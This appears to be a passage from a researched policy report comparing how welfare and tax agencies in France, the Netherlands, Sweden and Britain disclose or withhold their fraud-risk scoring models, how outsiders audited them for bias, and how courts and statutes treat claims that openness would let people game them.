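| Top 1% of scores, 2018 model | 49% |

According to the working group's minutes, long, large overpayments occur in 31 per cent of single parents' files and 18 per cent of all files, and single parents account for 27 per cent of these cases. The minutes don't give single parents' share of all claimants, but these figures imply that it is about 16 per cent.

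If CNAF could identify every long, large overpayment and checked some of them at random, about 27 per cent of the checks would fall on single parents. Under the score, their share is much higher because staff start with the highest-risk households, and single parents often have several risk factors at once. This can happen even if every household's risk is estimated correctly. The working group noted that the imbalance would shrink if CNAF did more checks, because staff would get further down the list.

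The plaintiffs also found that households with children, unemployed people and people from outside the European Union were over-represented among those with the highest scores. CNAF replied that its study was not reliable or significant enough to prove discrimination. The plaintiffs point out that the study covered everyone who claimed benefits in 2024, so it has no sampling error.

The claimants had already used old versions of the model to make a separate argument, about direct discrimination, and the published weights let them go through the new version variable by variable. For example, the first model multiplies the odds by 1.4 to 1.9 for recipients of the family supplement, which goes only to families with at least three children aged 3 to 21. CNAF argues that it needs facts like these to calculate benefits. The claimants answer that counting a family's children harms the family when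 the count is used to decide whom to investigate, though not when it is used to calculate benefits.

CNAF has also published a reason for nearly every factor, so outsiders can judge whether the reasons make sense. Some are convincing. For example, the odds fall to 0.3 times the baseline when a professional guardian manages the file, because the guardian helps with the declarations. The reason for one of the largest factors in the first model is much weaker. Households get a factor of 1.9 whether they declare that they receive maintenance payments or that they don't, and only households to which the question doesn't apply get a factor of 1. The variable therefore seems to identify people who have to fill in quarterly declarations and to have little to do with maintenance, which would be hard to notice without the weights.

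The code also contains details that the explanatory note leaves out. For example, the claimants found in the code that the factor for student children applies only to those over 16. But they didn't list the factor of 2.9 for corrections among the variables they object to, perhaps because it isn't tied to a protected characteristic.

### How closely checks follow the score

CNAF says that a person always decides whether to check a household. Inspectors can take other information into account, including how to plan an efficient round of visits. In its defence to the court, CNAF gave figures for the 2018 model showing how many households received a check within a year of their score:

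| Score | Households checked within 12 months |
|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 28% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 54% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 60% |
| 0.9 to 1 | 63% |

Some 37 per cent of households scoring above 0.9 were not checked, which the ethics committee's working group took as a sign that decisions were not automatic. But according to its minutes, staff check almost all households in the top 1 per cent of scores. Both can be true if many more than 1 per cent of households score above 0.9. The claimants add that national averages understate the score's influence, because each local office has its own effective cut-off and the table mixes different kinds of check.

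European data protection law restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect people. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can count as such a decision. CNAF argues that a check only obliges claimants to answer an inspector's questions. The Defender of Rights disagrees, saying that checks cause anxiety and intrude on people's private lives. Inspectors can visit a claimant's home and question the neighbours, and the claimants cite an account of one counting the toothbrushes. In 2025, in-person checks changed a household's benefits by €5,730 on average, and document checks by €470.

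The score may also influence inspectors after they have chosen a file. The claimants quote a study by Vincent Dubois, commissioned by CNAF, which found that inspectors tended to treat selection by the model as a presumption of fraud.

The close link between scores and checks also makes gaming more worthwhile. Under the 2018 model, a household that lowered its score from 0.95 to 0.65 would have moved from a group with a 63 per cent chance of a check to one with 28 per cent. Now that the weights are public, people can work out which changes would have an effect of that size. They still can't tell exactly how far down the list their local office will go.

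### When gaming would show up

CNAF's fraud report of April 2026 covers 2025, so it can't show how people responded to publication. The first signs would probably be in the income declarations. CNAF could look for corrections averaging just under €150 a month, or for households that make one large correction and then stop. It has every declaration since March 2025, including about three quarters of data from before publication. The factor depends on at least two quarterly declarations, so a change in behaviour might be visible by the second half of 2026. A general fall in corrections would be harder to interpret, because both honest and dishonest people might have stopped making them.

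Finding out whether the score has become less accurate will take longer. CNAF checks 6,000 random files a year, and the data from its 2023 survey end in March 2023. If CNAF keeps to that timetable, its 2027 survey will be the first to cover mostly declarations made after publication. The results might not be available until late 2027 or 2028.

One year's survey could detect only a large change. If 5 per cent of households still had repeated downward corrections, the survey would include about 300 of them. A fall in their overpayment rate from 48 to 38 per cent would be distinguishable from chance variation, but a fall to 43 per cent probably wouldn't. The 48 per cent is also an imperfect baseline, because the households it was measured on never saw a pre-filled form.

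Other changes will make the effect of publication hard to isolate. CNAF introduced the new model in the same month that it published the weights, and in March 2026 it planned to lengthen the minimum interval between score-based checks to 24 months. Pre-filled forms should prevent many errors, but their full effect won't appear until March 2027 because checks look back two years. CNAF expects its checks to recover less money in 2026 and 2027 because of the forms, so a drop in recoveries would not be good evidence of gaming. Five local offices began using the forms in October 2024, five months before the rest, which could help CNAF estimate the forms' effect. CNAF published the weights everywhere at once, so no similar comparison is possible for publication.

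If people learn to game the score, CNAF may be slow to respond. It plans to leave the model unchanged for several years, and it used the previous one from late 2019 until January 2026. CNAF gives as its reason that repeatedly retraining a model on the checks it selected can reinforce its biases. But CNAF could refit the weights to each new random sample without that risk, because the score doesn't determine which files are sampled. Refitting would also undo some of the damage from gaming, as it does in Frankel and Kartik's model.

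## Secret welfare models examined by outsiders

CNAF chose to publish its weights. For other welfare models, the tests journalists and campaigners could run depended on what they could get from the agencies. In Rotterdam they obtained the model without the results of its checks, and in Sweden only the results. Britain's DWP has released summary statistics, while Amsterdam shared nearly everything.

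### Rotterdam's boosted trees

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules, whether deliberately or by mistake. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people a year. Some had to show bank statements, and others received home visits.

The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years obtaining the model, which it examined with the magazine WIRED. Rotterdam answered information requests with the source code, the list of inputs and its own evaluations, and eventually handed over the model file. It refused to release the training data, citing privacy rather than gaming, and sent charts of each input instead. The journalists then found the training data, without names or addresses, in the code behind the charts. The city confirmed that it had released the data by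 accident and asked them to delete it.

The model was a boosted ensemble of 500 decision trees with 315 inputs. About 20 inputs were about language, and others recorded caseworkers' impressions, including comments on people's appearance.

To isolate the effect of one fact, the journalists copied the training data, changed that fact for everyone and left the rest alone. They counted a score as high-risk if it would have been in the top tenth of the original data. About 9 per cent of people had high-risk scores when everyone was recorded as a man, and about 11 per cent when everyone was recorded as a woman. Poor Dutch made a high-risk score 2.2 times as likely as good Dutch did. Parents were over-represented in the high-risk group by a factor of 1.7, but recording everyone as having one child produced a factor of only 1.09, so most of the over-representation came from other facts about parents'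 lives.

Changing several facts at once had larger effects. When the journalists gave everyone the profile of a migrant mother, more than 26 per cent had high-risk scores, over five times the share with the profile of a single Dutch man. Some of the altered records describe unlikely people, such as a 60-year-old with a small child, but artificial data gave mostly similar results.

None of this proves that the scores were wrong, because the groups with high scores might have broken the rules more often. The journalists couldn't check, since the city withheld the outcomes of individual investigations, again on privacy grounds. The training data gave better evidence of error:

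- About half the people in the data had broken a rule, compared with 21 per cent in a random sample of recipients.
- Many were there because of anonymous tips or campaigns aimed at particular groups, so the model could have learned whom the city used to suspect.
- Only 52 were under 27, whereas a representative set of that size would have had about 880. Yet age was by far the most important input, and younger people got higher scores.

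The city's own evaluation found the model 50 per cent better than random selection. If that refers to the share of checks that find a violation, about 32 of every 100 people the model picked would have broken a rule, compared with 21 of every 100 picked at random. An AI ethicist who reviewed the results for Lighthouse Reports called the model "essentially random guessing". That seems a little harsh, but 68 of every 100 people the model picked would still have done nothing wrong.

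Rotterdam had stopped using the model before the journalists received it. WIRED's article, republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, says the city paused it in 2021 after outside auditors found that people could not tell whether the model had flagged them and that some inputs risked biasing the results. The city told Lighthouse Reports that its own tests had also found bias, and that changing the inputs four times had not eliminated it. The city accepted the overall findings and agreed that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, but declined to share details of the replacement it was developing.

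Most of what the journalists found would be of little use to a cheat. Older people got lower scores, but recipients can't change their age, and knowing that the training data contained 52 young people doesn't help anyone hide income. Some address details are more sensitive. For example, living with roommates raised the score, and a recipient might be able to hide a roommate.

### Sweden's outcome data

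Sweden's Social Insurance Agency cited the risk of gaming to justify withholding almost everything about its models. According to Lighthouse Reports, which investigated with the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet, the agency refused for three years to disclose even how many people the models had flagged. The journalists once requested figures they knew were already in the agency's annual reports, and the agency replied that these were confidential.

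The journalists got their data from the ISF, the public body that supervises the agency. The ISF had examined a model for temporary parental benefit, which is paid to parents who miss work to care for a sick child, and concluded in a 2018 report that the model did not ensure equal treatment. The agency had refused to provide the dataset behind that report, but the ISF released it when the journalists requested it.

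The data covered 6,129 investigations from 2017 and recorded whether each one had found a mistake in the parent's application. The model had selected 5,082 of these cases, and the other 1,047 were chosen at random. Lighthouse Reports tested the results against six definitions of fairness. The table shows three of the comparisons, as ratios of the first group's rate to the second's.

| Groups | Chance of selection | Chance of selection for people with no mistake | Share of selections that found a mistake |
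|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign and Swedish background | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| Without and with a degree | 3.3 | Over 3 | 1.19 |
| Below and above median income | 3.0 | Over 3 | 1.09 |

A model can be equally reliable for two groups and still burden one of them more. Suppose 10,000 women and 10,000 men apply, and 2,000 in each group make a mistake. If the model selects 75 women and 50 men, and 40 per cent of those selected in each group made a mistake, it has selected 45 women and 30 men who made none.

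The agency could defend the last three rows by pointing out that checks on those groups found mistakes more often. A group may be over-represented among the riskiest cases even if its average risk is only slightly higher, as with single parents in France. The result for women is harder to defend, because they made no more mistakes than men in the random sample, and checks on the women the model selected were slightly less likely to find a mistake. The random sample had only about 460 men and 590 women, so it could have missed a difference of a few percentage points. The absolute risk of being selected was also small, at about one in 190 applicants.

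The agency had questioned whether the ISF's tests were an accepted way to measure equal treatment. It didn't dispute the journalists' calculations, but argued that being selected is not a disadvantage because a human investigator makes the final decision. That argument is hard to reconcile with the agency's own fairness procedure, which checks who gets selected.

The procedure is also lenient. A group fails the first step if its share among the people selected is double or half its share in the random sample, or differs by more than 30 percentage points. Men made up 44 per cent of the random sample, so the model could have selected seven women for every two men and still passed. A group that passes the first step skips the second, which checks how reliable the selections are. The agency would not say how the current model performed, because disclosing this might help people game it.

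The agency justified the secrecy with an estimate of fraud, which it refused to explain for the same reason. It says parents intentionally defraud this benefit of 800 million kronor (about €69 million) a year. For this estimate, it counts any application with two or more wrongly paid days as fraud, without establishing intent. Under that definition, nearly a quarter of applications with mistakes are fraudulent. With a minimum of four days, the figure would be just over 6 per cent. Convictions are rare, but they are a poor measure of fraud because intent is hard to prove in court.

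Some of the refusals are hard to justify as protection against gaming. A parent who learns that the model selects more women can't use that to avoid a check, and an explanation of the two-day definition would reveal nothing about the model's inputs. The agency had a better case for withholding the inputs, but without them Lighthouse Reports could not find out why the disparities arose.

After the investigation appeared in November 2024, Amnesty International called for the agency to stop using the system immediately, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish authorities urged to discontinue AI welfare system*. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* reports that Sweden's data protection authority became involved in June 2025 and that the agency later stopped using the model. The journalists' data were from 2017, so they can't show whether the model was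 still treating these groups differently when the agency stopped using it.

### Britain's model for Universal Credit advances

The DWP has also said that openness could help fraudsters, but pressure from Parliament and campaigners has led it to disclose more over time. Public Law Project's *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments* reports that the department turned down many information requests before a July 2022 audit report confirmed that it was using machine learning to detect fraud in Universal Credit. The department's top official, Peter Schofield, later told MPs that publishing too much could help fraudsters, according to The Stack's *Don’t worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs*. At the same hearing, a colleague promised analyses that the department could publish.

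The Public Law Project then used an information request to obtain an 11-page fairness analysis of the Advances model. The analysis found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, although the DWP saw "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment", according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. This table shows some of the ratios from a fuller assessment that the DWP published in July 2025, again comparing the first group with the second.

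| Groups | Chance that the model refers a request | Chance that staff decline a referred request |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 and 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55–65 and 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK and UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples and single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| With and without a reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The DWP treats the model as working well for a group if both ratios are above 1 or both are below it. By this test the model fails for people aged 55 to 65 and passes for couples, but the figures for couples look worse. The model referred couples' requests 83 per cent as often as single people's, yet staff declined the referred requests from couples only 24 per cent as often. If staff declined 40 of every 100 requests referred from single people, they would have declined only about 10 of every 100 from couples. Outsiders can spot this problem from the ratios the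 DWP published, without seeing the model's weights.

Referrals of non-UK nationals were about as reliable as referrals of UK nationals, but many more honest non-UK nationals must have faced a review. The DWP points out that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so some of the fraudulent requests in any group may come from people who don't belong to it. The assessment counts a referral as correct whenever staff refused the request, although staff can be wrong. It doesn't cover ethnicity, because too few people the model flagged had answered the department's optional equality questions.

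The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain after Brexit, has seen classified information from the DWP. The IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) states that this information satisfied the authority that neither nationality nor anything similar is a risk factor in the model. That could be true even though the model refers non-UK nationals more than twice as often, because other inputs may be related to nationality. But the IMA also concluded that EU citizens face no increased risk of disadvantage, and the public can't check how it reached that conclusion.

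In October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those referrals the department had upheld, and how the rates differed between protected groups. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave none of these figures. It stated that none of the department's AI or machine-learning models sends claims "directly" to fraud investigators.

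The reply can be accurate because it says "directly". The Advances model chooses whose requests an employee will check, and the employee decides whether to pay. But an MP who didn't already know about the model could easily conclude that the DWP doesn't use one. The department could have mentioned the ratios it had published 15 months earlier.

Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to choose claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. These Targeted Case Reviews check whether existing claims are correct. Staff found an error in 20 per cent of the claims they reviewed in 2024–25, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), so a good model could spare many honest people a review. The model could also affect far more people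 than the Advances model does. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026), in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, expect millions of claimants to be reviewed in the coming years.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In January 2023, while Amsterdam was still developing a model called Smart Check, journalists asked for the code and documents. The city supplied them at once and did not raise gaming as an objection. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* attributes this openness to the city's confidence that it had designed a fair system.

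Smart Check was meant to flag welfare applications that deserved a closer look, so that the city could investigate fewer people and find more errors. It used only 15 inputs, none of which was gender, nationality or ethnic background. The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of tree ensemble that mostly adds up a separate score for each input, so staff can see what each one contributes.

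Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so Lighthouse Reports designed tests, and the city ran them and returned the totals. The journalists had to trust these figures, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. But the totals showed how often the model was wrong for each group, which the journalists in Rotterdam never learned.

In a trial without consequences for applicants, experts re-examined applications from 2021 and 2022 that the model had flagged. The table shows the results for the first version of the model.

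| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants fared worse on the last. No realistic model can equalise all four measures when groups differ in how many applications deserve investigation. The city chose to equalise the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

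The city then retrained the model, giving past cases different weights. Among applications that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to those from people with non-Western nationalities. Among the other applications, it did the reverse. Before this change, applicants with non-Western nationalities had been almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with Western nationalities. Afterwards the two rates were nearly equal, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

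From June to August 2023 the city used the new version on all incoming applications. It now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 per cent more often than men. The number of investigations rose, but the share that found something barely changed. The city dropped the project that November.

The reasons for the failure are unclear. Over half of the training cases deserved investigation, whereas staff had normally flagged about 7 per cent of applicants, so the model probably flagged too many people. With a higher cut-off it would have flagged fewer, but the new bias might have remained. The city had also stopped screening applications by hand during the pilot, so it had no comparison group like the DWP's.

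Openness didn't make Smart Check fair, but it let outsiders see how a careful attempt at fairness had failed. The case also doesn't test whether applicants would game the model, because the journalists published their analysis in 2025, almost two years after the pilot, and none of the explanations they discuss involves applicants changing their answers.

### What the investigations can't measure

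Journalists and campaigners were looking for discrimination and had less reason to spend years on a model that seemed to work well, so their findings don't show how common such problems are. But the worst models may also have escaped scrutiny, because outsiders need some cooperation to examine one closely. Of the dozens of cities that Lighthouse Reports approached for its 2023 investigation, only Rotterdam handed over so much. Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, likewise describes most municipalities as much less forthcoming.

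Publicity also mattered less in some cases than in others. Rotterdam and Amsterdam had both stopped using their models before the journalists published anything. Sweden is the clearest example here of secrecy allowing a known problem to continue. The ISF criticised the parental benefit model in 2018, but the agency rejected the criticism and suspended the model only after the journalists published and the regulator intervened.

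None of the investigations measured how much fraud was prevented by keeping the models secret, and the available figures don't show it either. The DWP says its Advances model helped to more than halve the estimated scale of advances fraud. A letter to MPs, summarised by Beyond the Vote (2026), puts this fraud at £20–85 million in 2021–22 and £0–60 million in 2024–25. The ranges overlap, so the true figure could have been £50 million in both years. Even if fraud did fall, these figures don't show how much of the fall was due to the model, let alone to its secrecy.

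Fairness statistics can give fraudsters a hint. The DWP's ratios show that the model refers requests from people who report an illness only 37 per cent as often as other requests. Someone planning a false request might therefore report an illness, although the difference may come from other facts about those claimants. If many fraudsters did this, staff would decline a larger share of the referred requests that mention illness. The DWP could look for such a rise, but would have to separate it from the effect of the promised retraining. Random referrals would also catch false requests that the model had rated low-risk.

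## What courts and statutes accept as a reason for secrecy

Sweden's benefits agency withheld details of its model because they might help people game it. Rotterdam withheld its training data to protect the privacy of the welfare recipients in it. Companies that sell credit scores tend to say that competitors could copy their methods. The law treats these as separate grounds for secrecy, and a ruling on one may not settle the others.

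### What each ground protects

The law usually treats the risk of gaming as a harm to enforcement. Section 31 of Britain's Freedom of Information Act, which the DWP cites, exempts information whose release would, or would be likely to, prejudice tax collection. Using this exemption involves predicting how people will behave, so an agency could support its case with evidence like the Kenyan experiment or the Colombian records.

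Trade secret law protects a business from its rivals. EU law requires that the information is secret, that it has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A tax agency that built its own formula has no rivals, so it would struggle to show that secrecy gives the formula commercial value, but a software company that supplied the formula might be able to. It makes no difference whether people could game the formula, because one based entirely on facts that nobody can change could still be worth a lot to a competitor.

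The confidentiality of other people's data can justify withholding the cases an agency used to train its model, but rarely the model itself. The weights in CNAF's logistic regression, for example, summarise 12,000 household files without revealing what is in any one of them. However, some models, such as kernel machines, retain individual cases.

### SyRI and the missing safeguards

The Dutch government used SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) to link records from different public bodies and pick out people worth investigating for benefit fraud, tax fraud or breaches of labour law. A coalition of civil rights groups, joined by a trade union federation, sued the state. The judgment, Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), is an important precedent on secret fraud detection.

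Municipalities, the tax office and other bodies could ask the social affairs minister to run a SyRI project. Up to the hearing, they had done so only in what the state called problem districts. The law let projects use 17 categories of data, from work and housing to debts and health insurance. The risk model gave points for each warning sign, more for rarer ones, and dropped anyone below a cut-off. Analysts then reviewed the remaining cases and decided which to report to the agencies.

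The state would not disclose SyRI's risk model, the warning signs or the data it had used in particular projects, because people could then adjust their conduct. It withheld them from the court as well. The state said that SyRI merely compared existing records using a simple decision tree, but the court found that it could not check this.

The government had made the same argument in politics. According to AlgorithmWatch's *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned*, the political party D66 drafted a motion in 2018 calling for the state to publish the algorithms, or to hold a technical audit if it could not. State Secretary Tamara van Ark advised strongly against filing it and warned that potential offenders could adapt. Her warning is a reason not to publish the algorithms, but it does not apply to a confidential audit, because offenders would not see the results.

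AlgorithmWatch adds that people already knew or could guess many of the factors. The government itself had given parliament examples, such as a bank balance that rises sharply within a year, or someone who rents several lock-up garages and registers several vehicles in a short time. An earlier project had compared water use with the declared living arrangements of welfare recipients in 65 municipalities. Someone who had secretly moved in with a partner could have hidden this by leaving a tap running in the empty flat, at the cost of a higher water bill.

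Other warning signs were harder to exploit. One of the government's examples was a person who had declared a bank account with savings to the tax office but not to the benefit office. She could remove the discrepancy by complying and declaring the account to the benefit office too. She could also try to hide it from both, but that would be difficult if the tax office already had a record of it.

The court did not examine any of this, and it neither endorsed nor rejected the claim that people would adapt. It accepted that fraud was serious enough to justify some intrusion into private life, then asked whether the law contained enough protection to make up for the secrecy. The table shows its answers.

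| Safeguard | Why it was not enough |
|---|---|
| Analysts checked for false alarms | Their method of making the final selection was secret too |
| A national steering group advised on each project | Its advice was not binding, and its members had an interest in catching fraud |
| Each agency judged whether its own data were necessary | No independent body reviewed the whole project in advance |
| The data protection authority supervised the system | Its supervision was general and came afterwards |
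| People could ask whether they were in the register of risk reports | Nobody had to tell them that SyRI had processed their data, or that a report existed |

The court was also concerned that SyRI might pick people out because of low income or an immigrant background, and that nobody outside the system could tell whether it did. It concluded that the law violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The government did not appeal, according to the campaign group Privacy First.

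However, the court refused to order the state to give the claimants the risk models. The law provided neither insight into the model nor "further legal safeguards to compensate for this lack of insight". A government could therefore try to keep its next model secret by letting an independent inspector examine it. A court might also accept a narrower system, since this one distinguished SyRI from earlier cases in which agencies had exchanged a limited set of data and could justify their risk profiles with objective criteria.

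### What a company must explain about a score

EU data protection law gives people who face a fully automated decision a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment firm, had rated her a bad risk. When she asked for an explanation, the firm sent her information suggesting that her credit was very good and said it had given certain facts about her equal weight.

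An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she should receive the mathematical formula, the value the firm had given to each fact about her, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the calculation. The CJEU instead required the firm to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for her to understand which of her data it used and to contest the decision. A complex formula would not be enough, because she might not understand it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

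That kind of explanation is the most useful both to an honest person and to someone trying to game the model. The invented French family would learn more from "without your corrections, your score would have been 40 per cent instead of 66" than from a page of odds ratios. But it would learn about only one set of facts, and still not know the rest of the formula.

A company can't refuse to explain just because it claims the information includes trade secrets or other people's data. It has to give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that EU law doesn't allow this, because the interests must be weighed case by case and a country can't fix the result in advance.

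### The SCHUFA ruling

Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied these principles on 21 October 2026, in four cases against the credit bureau SCHUFA. Rijo (2026) describes the written judgments in detail in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*. Each claimant had received a letter in 2023 listing the scores that SCHUFA had sent to its customers, with a risk rating for each type of data, such as past defaults or recent applications for credit. The claimants wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated the scores.

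SCHUFA won all four appeals, and a court in Dresden has to hear the cases again. But the judges said that if a score really decided whether a business would deal with someone, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and weighed the ratings against each other. It can't refuse just by calling its method a business secret. However, the judges doubted whether the right to this explanation covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves.

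Claimants still have to show that a score was decisive, but the court made this easier. If SCHUFA sends a bank a score and the bank turns the customer down soon afterwards, courts will presume that the score was the reason, so customers no longer need evidence from inside the bank (Hubrig 2026, *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*). Hubrig objects that, under the ruling, people get the deeper explanation only after a score has harmed them. In her view, this turns a right to control one's own data into a way of limiting damage.

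The same condition would make gaming harder, because a person couldn't ask for the weights and adjust to them until she had been turned down. But a firm that handled complaints for thousands of rejected customers could still piece together much of the formula from the explanations they received.

The ruling concerns letters from 2023, and both the score and the law have since changed. SCHUFA began moving to a new score with 12 criteria in the spring of 2026. A new Section 37a of Germany's data protection act took effect on 20 November. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the consumer federation vzbv, describes the section as the country's first comprehensive statutory basis for scoring.

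### How far the credit rulings reach fraud checks

Tax and benefit agencies in the EU must also follow data protection law, but a person seeking an explanation of a fraud score faces several obstacles that a rejected bank customer does not.

She would have to show that the score affected her significantly. A refused contract is an obvious harm, but CNAF and Sweden's Social Insurance Agency deny that being selected for a check is harmful. The Hague District Court, however, found that SyRI's risk reports significantly affected people even if no investigation followed, because the government could keep the reports for two years and share them with the police.

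She would also have to show that the decision was automated, and that depends largely on which step counts as the decision. An employee usually makes the decision to refuse a benefit, but the model may select cases for checking on its own. The Hague District Court left this question open. In France, the selection looks close to automatic for the highest-scoring households, but less so further down the list.

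Even if she succeeded on both points, a statute could still limit what she learns. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows countries to restrict this right to protect tax collection, social security or the detection of crime. Any restriction must be necessary and proportionate, and the law must specify its scope and the safeguards against abuse. A law that exempted every fraud model, regardless of its contents, would look a lot like the Austrian rule on trade secrets. But the CJEU's case did not involve an enforcement exemption, and the court might allow governments more room than credit bureaus.

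### Can a simple yes help fraudsters?

Thomas Elsbury runs a business specialising in research tax relief. In December 2023 he asked Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), whether the team that checks claims for this relief used large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and under what rules. HMRC responded with an unusually strong version of the argument that disclosure helps people game the system, although his request wasn't about a scoring model.

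HMRC at first confirmed that it held the information but refused to release it, and it repeated this after an internal review. While the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), was investigating, HMRC began refusing to say whether it held any information.

The ICO sided with HMRC. According to its *Decision notice* (2024), confirming that HMRC used the technology would encourage fraudsters to look for ways round it, and denying it would encourage them because they would have nothing to get round. Leaving them unsure was therefore "a powerful deterrent".

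The two halves of this argument are hard to reconcile if fraudsters care only about their chance of getting caught. Suppose HMRC catches 10 per cent of false claims without AI and 20 per cent with it, and a fraudster thinks it is equally likely to be using AI or not. She expects a 15 per cent chance of being caught. If HMRC denies using AI, her estimate falls to 10 per cent, but if it confirms that it does, her estimate rises to 20 per cent, which should put her off. Confirmation can help her only if she also learns something from it about how to beat the system, and she learns very little from the mere fact that a team uses AI.

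A better argument for refusing to answer is that if HMRC answered whenever the truth was harmless and refused only when it was sensitive, people could work out the sensitive answers from its refusals. But a policy of never answering works only if an agency follows it from the start, and HMRC had already answered twice.

Elsbury appealed and won, in First-tier Tribunal's *Thomas Elsbury v The Information Commissioner* (2025). British law requires an agency that relies on this exemption to satisfy a three-part test:

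1. The harm must be to an interest that the exemption protects, here the collection of tax.
2. The harm must be real, and disclosure must be what causes it.
3. The harm must be certain or likely enough to occur.

The First-tier Tribunal found that HMRC had supplied arguments, some of them confidential, but no evidence. It called the risk of more fraud "unsubstantiated and unevidenced" and HMRC's change of position untenable. It also thought it plausible that secrecy was doing harm by creating distrust that drove away honest claimants as well as fraudsters. Elsbury said that annual claims had fallen from between 80,000 and 90,000 to 66,000, and that some small companies were repaying relief of £5,000 to £10,000 to avoid a dispute with HMRC.

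The tribunal was less demanding about Elsbury's evidence that HMRC was using AI, which included American spellings and dashes in its letters. People also write that way, but nobody challenged him, because the regulator didn't attend the hearing and HMRC was not a party. The tribunal's full reasons for rejecting the link between disclosure and fraud are in a confidential annex, so other applicants can't easily reuse them. Its decisions also don't bind later tribunals.

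The order was also narrower than some coverage implied. It gave HMRC 35 working days to state whether it held the information, after which HMRC could either release it or refuse again and give its grounds. City AM's *HMRC must disclose AI involvement in tax decisions* describes the order as a ruling that HMRC must disclose whether it uses AI in key decisions on the relief.

### The French exemptions

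France has some of the broadest duties to disclose government algorithms. Under its code on relations between the public and the administration, an agency that bases a decision about a person on an algorithm must tell that person. On request, it must explain the algorithm's main features, including the weights applied to the person's own case. Agencies with at least 50 staff must also publish the rules of the main algorithms they use for such decisions.

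All these duties exempt information whose release would harm the detection or prevention of offences "of any kind". The exemption requires harm, so it doesn't automatically cover everything a fraud department does. It also fits some models badly. CNAF's score, for example, is used to find honest mistakes as well as fraud, and an honest mistake on a form is not an offence. An agency can reply that it can't tell the two apart before checking, or that choosing whom to check is not a "decision" in the first place. The pending case over CNAF's 2018 model may not settle either point.

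France's Constitutional Council attached a condition to this secrecy in 2018. If an agency can't explain how an algorithm works without revealing protected information, it may not base a decision about a person on that algorithm alone. An agency can therefore keep a fraud model secret, but a member of its staff has to make the decision. As in the Netherlands, secrecy is lawful only if something else protects the people affected, but France relies on a human decision instead of an outside inspection.

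### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places its main duties on "high-risk" systems, a category defined mostly by a list of uses. The list includes systems that public bodies use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It is debatable whether the list covers a model used only to select claims for checking. An agency could argue that such a model is not used to decide eligibility, and critics could answer that the checks are meant to establish whether to reduce or reclaim a benefit.

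The Act's list of high-risk systems also includes those used for law enforcement, but its preamble explains that this should not include the administrative work of tax and customs authorities. A model that selects ordinary tax audits therefore probably falls outside the high-risk rules, while one that a tax authority uses for criminal investigations may be covered.

For systems that are covered, how much the public learns depends on the field:

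| Use | Entry in the EU database | Description of inputs and logic |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit eligibility | Public | Brief |
| Law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control | Only for the Commission and certain national authorities | None |
| Ordinary tax audits | Probably none | None |

Even the public entries need only a short description, far less than CNAF has published. The enforcement exemption is also broader than it needs to be. Agencies could describe a police model's inputs in a confidential database without helping any offender, but the Act doesn't require them to.

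People affected by a decision based on a listed high-risk system also have a right to an explanation of the system's role, unless EU or national law restricts this right. Unlike the GDPR right, it applies even if a human made the final decision.

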